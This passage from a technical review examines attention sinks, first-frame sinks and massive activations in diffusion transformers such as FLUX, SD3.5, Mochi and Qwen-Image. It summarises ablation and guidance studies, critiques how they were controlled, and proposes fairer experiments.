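Binglei Li and colleagues also compared three edits to the 50 heads with the strongest sinks in each model. They lowered the sinks' logits by 10, set the sinks' values to zero, or removed the heads. The table shows the average change across GenEval, DPG-Bench, HPS-v2 and ImageReward, another model of human preferences.

| Edit | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
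|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the logits | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Set the values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Remove the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

They take the larger drop from removing the values as a sign that the values hold useful information. The drop could also come from losing a constant, as it does when massive activations in language models are set to zero. Replacing the values with the sinks' average values, rather than removing them, would distinguish the two explanations.

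Removing other heads also lowers scores. In Z-Image, removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the average by 2.36%, compared with 1.84% for 50 random heads and 1.60% for the 50 with the weakest sinks. Most of the difference comes from GenEval, where the model scored 72.9 without the strongest sink heads and 74.0 without the random ones. On DPG-Bench, removing the strongest sink heads lowered the score slightly less than removing random ones. So sink heads are at most a little more important than other heads in this model.

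In Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, the attention heads that attend most to template tokens appear less important than the average head. Maohua Li and colleagues tested three sets of heads, each time removing 288 of the model's 1,440 during the last 80% of the denoising steps. The GenEval score fell from 76.1 to 75.5 without the heads that attend most to the prompt, to 69.6 without those that attend most to template tokens, and to 51.3 without a random set. Removing the random set probably did so much damage because it included heads that connect image patches with each other. In a separate test, removing even a small fraction of those heads broke the picture into disconnected pieces.

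These results conflict less than they seem to. Binglei Li and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they focus on one token of any kind, while Maohua Li and colleagues ranked them by their total attention to template tokens. A head can score high on either measure and still have other functions, so we can learn little about the sink itself by removing the head. Removing heads only in later steps also doesn't test any contribution they make at the start, when the main content of the image forms.

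Mochi is the clearest case of a model with expendable sink heads. Wen and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if more than half the tokens attended heavily to one position. Their example video kept its quality when they zeroed the output of all these heads, about 4% of the total, but got worse when they zeroed the same number of random heads. The sink tokens also have much smaller value vectors than other tokens, so these heads contribute little, like the no-op heads in language models.

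But the random heads were not matched to the sink heads for depth. Mochi's sinks appear only in the last four of its 48 layers, and over 80% of the heads in the last two layers consistently have them. The random heads were presumably spread over the whole network, so errors introduced in earlier layers had more layers in which to grow. The comparison also uses example videos rather than a benchmark.

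### Training models with fewer sinks

Editing a finished model puts it in unfamiliar states, which retraining avoids. Wen and colleagues reset the last four layers of a Mochi variant and retrained them while keeping the rest fixed. The sinks disappeared and the model still generated videos, so these sinks came from the original training, and the architecture did not require them.

In *TSGate*, Boyu Zhang, Yifan Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image DiTs from scratch on 100 million images whose captions followed a fixed format with headings. In the ordinary model, heading markers and separators received more than 20 times the attention of an average token. They compared this model with two others that multiply each attention output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which lets a head output nothing without using a sink. In the standard version, the gate depends on the token's hidden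 state, and TSGate adds a term that depends directly on the timestep.

| Model | GenEval | DPG-Bench, original short prompts | DPG-Bench, prompts in the training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.7861 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Standard gate | 0.7862 | 59.0 | 78.3 |
| TSGate | 0.8064 | 60.7 | 79.4 |

The standard gate suppressed sinks the most, at least in the first layer, but did not change the GenEval score. A model can therefore generate good images without strong sinks, though removing them does not by itself improve the images. The best model had an intermediate level of sinks.

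Boyu Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first denoising steps, when the image is mostly noise and its content has to come from the text. At the noisiest step, in the layer they plotted, about 31% of image tokens' attention went to text in TSGate, compared with 23% in the ordinary model and 15% with the standard gate. TSGate's gate scales the output after attention, so it does not raise attention to text directly, and the model must have learned this pattern in training. Reversing the order in which TSGate applies its timestep terms lowered the score on short prompts by 2.6 points. This shows that the gate's timing matters, but not that early attention to the text is the reason.

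They also link sinks to poor results on prompts in an unfamiliar format, because such prompts lack the usual heading markers. Their test gives little support for this. Deleting the headings lowered the ordinary model's DPG-Bench score from 78.6 to 77.2, but shuffling the sections, which keeps the headings, lowered it about as much, to 77.1. The drop seems to come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of the sink tokens.

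### The first frame of a video

Several groups report that video DiTs attend strongly to the first frame. *CineTrans* (2025) found that in certain layers of the video model Wan2.1, all visual tokens give high attention to the first time slice of the latent. Aiyue Chen, Guang Lian and colleagues (2025) call this the "First Frame Sink" in *RainFusion2.0*. They report, without giving measurements, that leaving out attention to the first frame noticeably degrades the video, so their method for speeding up Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo1.5 always keeps it.

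This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found no sinks in Wan and only harmless ones in Mochi. The disagreement is mostly about definition, because Wen and colleagues looked for single tokens and the other groups looked at a whole frame. Suppose a video has 20 latent frames of 1,500 tokens each, and the first frame receives 30% of the attention, spread evenly. Each of its tokens would get 0.02%, only six times an even share, so no single token would stand out even though the frame as a whole would.

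The first frame is worth attending to for its content, because it shows the people, objects and setting that later frames have to match. Su and colleagues describe two methods for generating long videos that make use of this. *Rolling Forcing* keeps the keys and values of the first frames as a fixed reference, and *Deep Sink* reserves half of its attention window for such tokens. Both methods borrow the idea of a sink from language models, but a stored frame could help simply by showing the model what the scene looks like.

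*VMonarch* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calls the first frame an anchor for the whole video. When attention was approximated to save computation, the first frame lost fine detail, and computing its attention in full restored the detail. This correction changes only the information the first frame takes from the rest of the video, so the result shows that the approximation handled the first frame badly, but not that later frames depend on it.

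In Mochi, the first latent frame may contain both sinks and useful content. Most of the sink tokens are in this frame, where their positions are scattered and vary by prompt. The heads that attend to them are expendable, but the frame's other tokens could still matter to other heads. In Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo1.5, the reported loss of quality when a whole frame is masked suggests that the frame is more likely to hold useful content than to act as a sink, but masking it also removes any sink function it has.

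A direct test would keep the attention weights on the first frame but replace its value vectors with averages over many unrelated videos. The video should hardly change if the frame is only a sink, but people and objects should drift from how they first looked if later frames use its content. Applying the same replacement to a frame from the middle of the video would show whether the effect is specific to the first frame.

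## What massive activations do in diffusion transformers

Massive activations in DiTs belong to particular channels, whereas attention sinks and high-norm tokens are properties of particular tokens. In language models, massive activations occur at one or two tokens and act like a bias term. In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that in text-to-image DiTs, every image patch in every picture has extreme values in the same one or two channels. These are channels 154 and 1446 out of 3,072 in FLUX, and channel 676 out of 2,432 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5). Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has an older, non-DiT design, has no such channels.

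One threshold used for massive activations in diffusion transformers (DiTs) is about 100 times the median magnitude, looser than the one for language models. Channel 676 in SD3.5 averages −44.5, while the median magnitude is 0.21. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who set the stricter threshold, also distinguish massive activations from "outlier features", which are channels with large values at many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none in the channels with massive activations. The DiT pattern looks more like outlier features, so findings about massive activations in language models may not apply to it.

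An activation value shared by all patches can't turn one patch into a sink. If it adds the same vector to every patch's key, a query's logits for all patches shift by the same amount (ignoring position encoding), so the patches' attention weights relative to each other don't change after softmax. In an MMDiT, the shift could still move attention between the image and the text. The shared value also raises the norm of every patch's hidden state by a similar amount, which is consistent with the nearly uniform patch norms in SD3.5.

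### The link to adaptive layer normalisation

Gan, Tu and colleagues link the massive channels to α, the gate in adaptive layer normalisation, which they call the residual scaling factor. Because all patches share the gate, a large value in one channel amplifies that channel of every block's output across the whole image. As an invented example, suppose each block outputs −0.5 in some channel on every patch. With a gate of 4, each block adds −2 to the channel, so 20 blocks add −40, compared with −2 if the gate is 0.2.

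*Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same group, reports that the channels with massive activations are the ones where the gate peaks in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), SD3.5, FLUX and the original DiT-XL. In DiT-XL, massive activations appear in all layers and within the first 50,000 training steps.

The match is a correlation, and a large gate alone does not explain the massive activations. The block's output must also be similar on all patches, because the channel stays close to −44.5 across an SD3.5 image. A direct test would be to lower the gate in that one channel and check whether the massive activations disappear.

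The gate depends on both the timestep and the prompt, but far more on the timestep. Gan, Zhao and colleagues found that the massive value in SD3 stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise decreased.

Normalisation at the start of the next block makes the massive values much smaller before they reach the attention layer. As in language models, this step divides a token's values by their overall size, which depends mostly on the massive values, so it shrinks all the other channels too. Setting a massive channel to zero therefore makes every other channel larger after normalisation.

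### A nuisance for matching points

Gan, Tu and colleagues used DiT features to match points between images, such as the left ear of a cat in two photos. They added noise to each real photo, fed it into the model, took the hidden states from a middle block, and matched each point to the patch in the other photo with the highest cosine similarity. The SPair-71k benchmark counts a match as correct if it is close enough to the right point, relative to the size of the object. On this benchmark, FLUX's raw features matched 29.9% of the points correctly, compared with 57.7% for features from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

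Large shared values can cause such errors by making plain patches look similar to everything. Suppose the massive channels form the same vector of length 50 on every patch, and the remaining channels form a vector of length 20 on the patch to be matched. In the remaining channels, the correct patch also has length 20 and has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the patch to be matched, while a plain background patch has length 5 and a similarity of zero. Over all channels, the cosine similarity is 0.917 for the correct patch and 0.924 for the background patch, so the background patch becomes the match.

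The method, DiTF, applies the model's own adaptive layer normalisation to the features before comparing them. This raised FLUX's score to 65.3%, and zeroing the few channels that were still unusually large raised it to 67.1%. Most of the effect again comes from the timestep. In a separate comparison, FLUX scored 60.9% with normalisation based on the timestep alone, 63.6% with the timestep and prompt, and 20.3% with the prompt alone. *ReaDiT Guidance* (2026) applies the same kind of normalisation before predicting spatial properties from DiT features.

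Gan, Tu and colleagues conclude that massive channels hold little local information because their values vary little across patches relative to their mean. That is a poor measure, since adding a constant to a channel lowers its relative variation without removing any information. The absolute variation gives a different picture for FLUX:

| Channel, ranked by average magnitude | SD3.5: mean ± spread | FLUX: mean ± spread |
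|---|---|---|
| 1st | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |
| 20th | −0.25 ± 2.07 | 0.49 ± 2.92 |

The massive channel in SD3.5 varies less than ordinary channels, but both massive channels in FLUX vary more, so they could hold a lot of information about individual patches.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) revised the group's earlier view in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*. They found structured spatial patterns in the massive channels and added these channels back to the features after rescaling each one across the image. Compared with adaptive normalisation alone, this raised the SPair-71k score from 64.4% to 64.7% and lowered the depth-estimation error from 0.231 to 0.220. Adding the channels back without rescaling made both results worse than normalisation alone. The massive channels thus contain some useful spatial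 information, but their large values make the features worse unless they are rescaled. These results are only weak evidence about the channels' role in generation, because the model never compares patches by the cosine similarity of their raw hidden states.

### Local detail

Gan, Zhao and colleagues set the channels with massive activations to zero on all patches after a single block, then let the remaining blocks run normally. In SD3, they zeroed one channel out of 1,536. The images kept their objects, colours and layout but lost fine texture and small features such as eyes and hair.

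The researchers compared each edited image with the original using four automatic scores. The edited image scored higher 51% of the time on CLIP and 46% on BLIP, which both measure how well an image fits the prompt. It scored higher only 2.8% of the time on HPS-v2.1, which predicts human preference, and 7.8% on a score for aesthetic quality. They conclude that massive activations produce local detail and have little effect on meaning.

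The scores support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. HPS-v2.1 and the aesthetic score respond to many kinds of visible flaw, not just missing detail, so the claim about detail depends mainly on the example images. Win rates also don't show how large the damage is.

Their method, Detail Guidance, makes use of the damaged images. At each denoising step, the model makes a normal prediction $D$ and a second prediction $D_m$ with the massive channels set to zero after block *m*. It then moves away from the second one:

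$$\hat{D} = D + w \, (D - D_m)$$

This has the same form as Register Guidance and classifier-free guidance (CFG). The weight *w* is between 1 and 4. The table shows scores without and with Detail Guidance on prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

| Model | CFG | BLIP score | HPS-v2.1 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | No | 66.74 → 76.52 | 21.84 → 28.65 | 5.58 → 6.01 |
| SD3 | Yes | 87.01 → 86.32 | 28.23 → 29.87 | 5.80 → 6.03 |
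| SD3.5 | No | 70.09 → 83.66 | 23.65 → 29.23 | 5.94 → 6.16 |
| SD3.5 | Yes | 92.62 → 91.61 | 29.90 → 30.70 | 6.01 → 6.18 |
| FLUX | No | 57.60 → 80.55 | 19.33 → 27.88 | 5.50 → 6.13 |
| FLUX | Yes | 87.76 → 86.23 | 29.16 → 29.25 | 5.96 → 6.12 |

With CFG, which people normally use, guidance based on the massive channels improves quality modestly and slightly lowers the BLIP score, which measures fit to the prompt. Without CFG, it raises the BLIP score sharply, by 23 points in FLUX. This rise suggests that the massive channels affect more than fine detail, although sharper objects may also be easier for BLIP to recognise.

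*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* develops the method further. It selects every channel whose average magnitude exceeds a set multiple of the median, measured once on a small set of samples. Instead of setting these channels to zero, it multiplies them by

$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-12(t - 0.5)}}$$

where *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image). The factor is about 0.998 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0.002 at the end, so the second prediction loses the massive channels mainly in the late steps, when fine detail forms. Both predictions share all the blocks before the edit, so the model only has to repeat the later ones. An SD3 image takes 3.5 seconds this way and 4.3 with CFG. The edit can also cover only the patches in a chosen region, which in the example images sharpens that region and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

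In an ablation on SD3 without CFG, guidance from random channels raised HPS-v2.1 from 21.84 to 23.42. Guidance from massive channels raised it to 27.16 with a fixed factor and to 28.65 with the schedule. But the 2025 paper had already reported 28.65 without a schedule, and its other scores for SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX in this test are also identical to those in the 2026 paper, so it is unclear how much the schedule adds. The comparison with random channels would also be fairer if they had a larger *w*, because setting them to zero changes the prediction very little, which makes $D - D_m$ small and the guidance weak.

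### Meaning

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations carry the meaning of the prompt. They studied three versions of FLUX, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. For each image and layer, they ranked channels by the absolute value of their mean activation over all tokens and called the top *k* massive.

In the first experiment, setting the channels with massive activations to zero at every layer and denoising step made both image quality and the fit to the prompt collapse. Setting the same number of the weakest channels to zero had only a limited effect. Editing the massive-activation channels in the text tokens reduced the fit to the prompt about as much as editing them in the image tokens, but damaged general image quality less.

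*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provided the idea for this test. It studied the vector that feeds adaptive layer normalisation in models that generate ImageNet classes. This vector is the sum of the class and timestep embeddings. In one model, removing the 762 smallest of its 1,152 dimensions only raised FID from 7.2 to 9.2 (lower is better). Removing the two largest raised it to 7.8, and removing the eight largest raised it to 524. The result shows how much the outcome can depend on the number of dimensions removed, although these dimensions are not the massive channels of the hidden state. Edits to one or two channels may not be comparable with edits to a larger group.

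In the second experiment, Turri and colleagues used the top 12 channels to locate the main subject of a picture. They divided the patches into two clusters based on their values in these channels and labelled the cluster with the higher normalised values as the subject. They compared the resulting mask with one from a segmentation model using mean intersection over union (mIoU). Intersection over union is the area that both masks assign to a region divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average of this ratio for the subject and the background. In FLUX.2-klein, the top 12 channels reached an mIoU of about 0.5 at the best layer. The 12 weakest channels scored about 0.2, and random channels scored between the two.

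The top channels clearly contain information about where the subject is, but their mIoU of 0.5 is less impressive when compared with chance. If the subject covers 30% of the picture, assigning half of the patches to it at random gives an mIoU of about 0.32. The weakest channels do worse than that, probably because the method often labels the background as the subject, and this exaggerates the gap between them and the top channels. Most of the 12 channels are probably not massive by the earlier definition, since Gan, Tu and colleagues found only two massive channels in an earlier FLUX model.

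The third experiment, activation transport, moves content between two images generated from the same noise with different prompts:

1. Generate the source image and find its subject mask from the top channels.
2. Start generating the target image.
3. At every step, in the middle layers, replace the target's values with the source's values, but only in the selected channels and inside the mask.

The resulting images combine the source's subject with the target's scene, adapting the subject to the new lighting and perspective. The method also works with a photo as the source. People preferred it to TokenVerse, an existing technique, in all five models, and favoured it for faithfulness to the subject in 57% to 92% of comparisons.

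However, the best results came from moving 1,024 channels (512 in SANA1.5). That is a third of the 3,072 channels in the first two FLUX models' hidden state, not a "few channels". Turri and colleagues also tried moving 1,024 random channels or the 1,024 weakest ones. For every version in the table, they chose the mask in the same way, from the top channels. The table shows the result's similarity to the source multiplied by its similarity to the target, both measured with DINOv2 features.

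| Model | Random channels | Weakest channels | Top channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 14.8 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 18.5 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| SANA1.5 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 |

Only Qwen-Image shows a large advantage for the top channels. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, choosing the top or the weakest channels makes almost no difference, so their information about the subject must be spread over many channels. The weakest channels can transfer content because a channel that is strongly positive on the subject and strongly negative elsewhere could have a mean near zero and rank among the weakest.

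### Can the timestep set the size and the prompt the content?

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* confirms that the timestep mainly determines the magnitude of massive activations and that the prompt has negligible effect. This seems to contradict the claim that the same channels carry the meaning of the prompt. But the value of channel *d* on patch *n* has two parts:

$$x_{n,d} = m_d(t) + \delta_{n,d}$$

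The finding about prompts concerns the level $m_d(t)$, which all patches share. The deviation $\delta_{n,d}$ is specific to each patch and can still depend on the prompt, because it differs between patches that show the subject and patches that show the background.

The subject masks use only the patches' deviations from a channel's level, since adding the same number to a channel on every patch does not change the clusters. Transport also moves mainly deviations, because both images are at the same timestep and so have nearly the same level in the massive channels. Both results are therefore compatible with a level that does not depend on the prompt. The collapse after setting channels to zero is harder to interpret, because that edit removes the level as well as the deviations. In FLUX's strongest channel, the level is about 40 and the spread about 4, so most of what the edit removes depends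 little on the prompt.

The prompt also has a plausible way to affect only the deviations. The text reaches adaptive layer normalisation through a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, and the resulting gates are the same for every patch. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, removed this vector from FLUX schnell, and the CLIP score fell by 0.3 points for long prompts and 1.1 for short ones. The score did not change in HiDream-Fast, and several recent models omit the vector. Most of the prompt's content must therefore arrive through attention, which can give each patch different information. The researchers could still lengthen a person's hair or modernise a car by amplifying the difference between the summary vectors for two prompts.

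### Why the disruption tests disagree

Gan, Zhao and colleagues found that images keep their meaning without massive activations, and Turri and colleagues found that they lose it. The two groups ran quite different experiments:

| | Gan, Zhao and colleagues | Turri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | One or two, fixed for each model | Top *k*, chosen for each image and layer |
| Place of the edit | One block | Every layer |
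| Control | Equal number of random channels | Equal number of the weakest channels |
| Fit to the prompt | About the same | Falls sharply |

When the edit affects only one block, later blocks can partly rebuild the channel because their gates are also large in that channel. Editing every layer prevents this, but may also remove ordinary channels that carry information about the prompt. Both results could therefore be correct, but neither isolates what the massive channels do.

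Both controls are weak. In FLUX, the strongest channel is over 300 times as large as the median one, so zeroing it changes the hidden state far more than zeroing a typical channel. Zeroing a typical channel may do little harm simply because the change is small. Mingjie Sun and colleagues used a similar control in language models, where zeroing activations of median size did no harm, but their stronger evidence came from replacing the massive values with their averages.

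Layer normalisation adds to the problem because it enlarges the other channels when the massive ones are set to zero. In the earlier example, the massive channels have a combined length of 50 and the others 20, for a total squared length of 2,900. Setting the massive channels to zero leaves 400, so after normalisation every other channel is $\sqrt{2900/400} \approx 2.7$ times as large as before. The image could then deteriorate because the other channels are too large, even if the massive channels held no information.

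### A fairer test

A fairer experiment would make changes of equal size. In the same example, reducing the massive channels by 20% changes the hidden state by a vector of length 10. The control would set enough ordinary channels to zero to produce a change of the same length, which removes a quarter of the ordinary channels' total squared length. A second control would add a random vector of length 10 to the ordinary channels, using the same vector on every patch because the massive channels also change in the same way on every patch. In all three conditions, the later normalisation steps should use the mean and standard deviation from the unedited run, so that the edit does not rescale the other channels.

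The researchers should repeat this with changes of several sizes, since even a matched change can push an ordinary channel to values it never has in training. They should also run each edit on the same channels, once in a single block and once in all blocks, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from where the edit is made.

An experiment could separate the effect of the massive channels' average level from the effect of their deviations by replacing each channel's value on every patch with its average over many images at the same layer and timestep. If the channels act only as a bias, the images should hardly change. If the deviations carry local detail, the images should lose texture but keep the right objects. If the deviations carry meaning that the model can't get from other channels, objects should disappear or change, and the GenEval score should fall.
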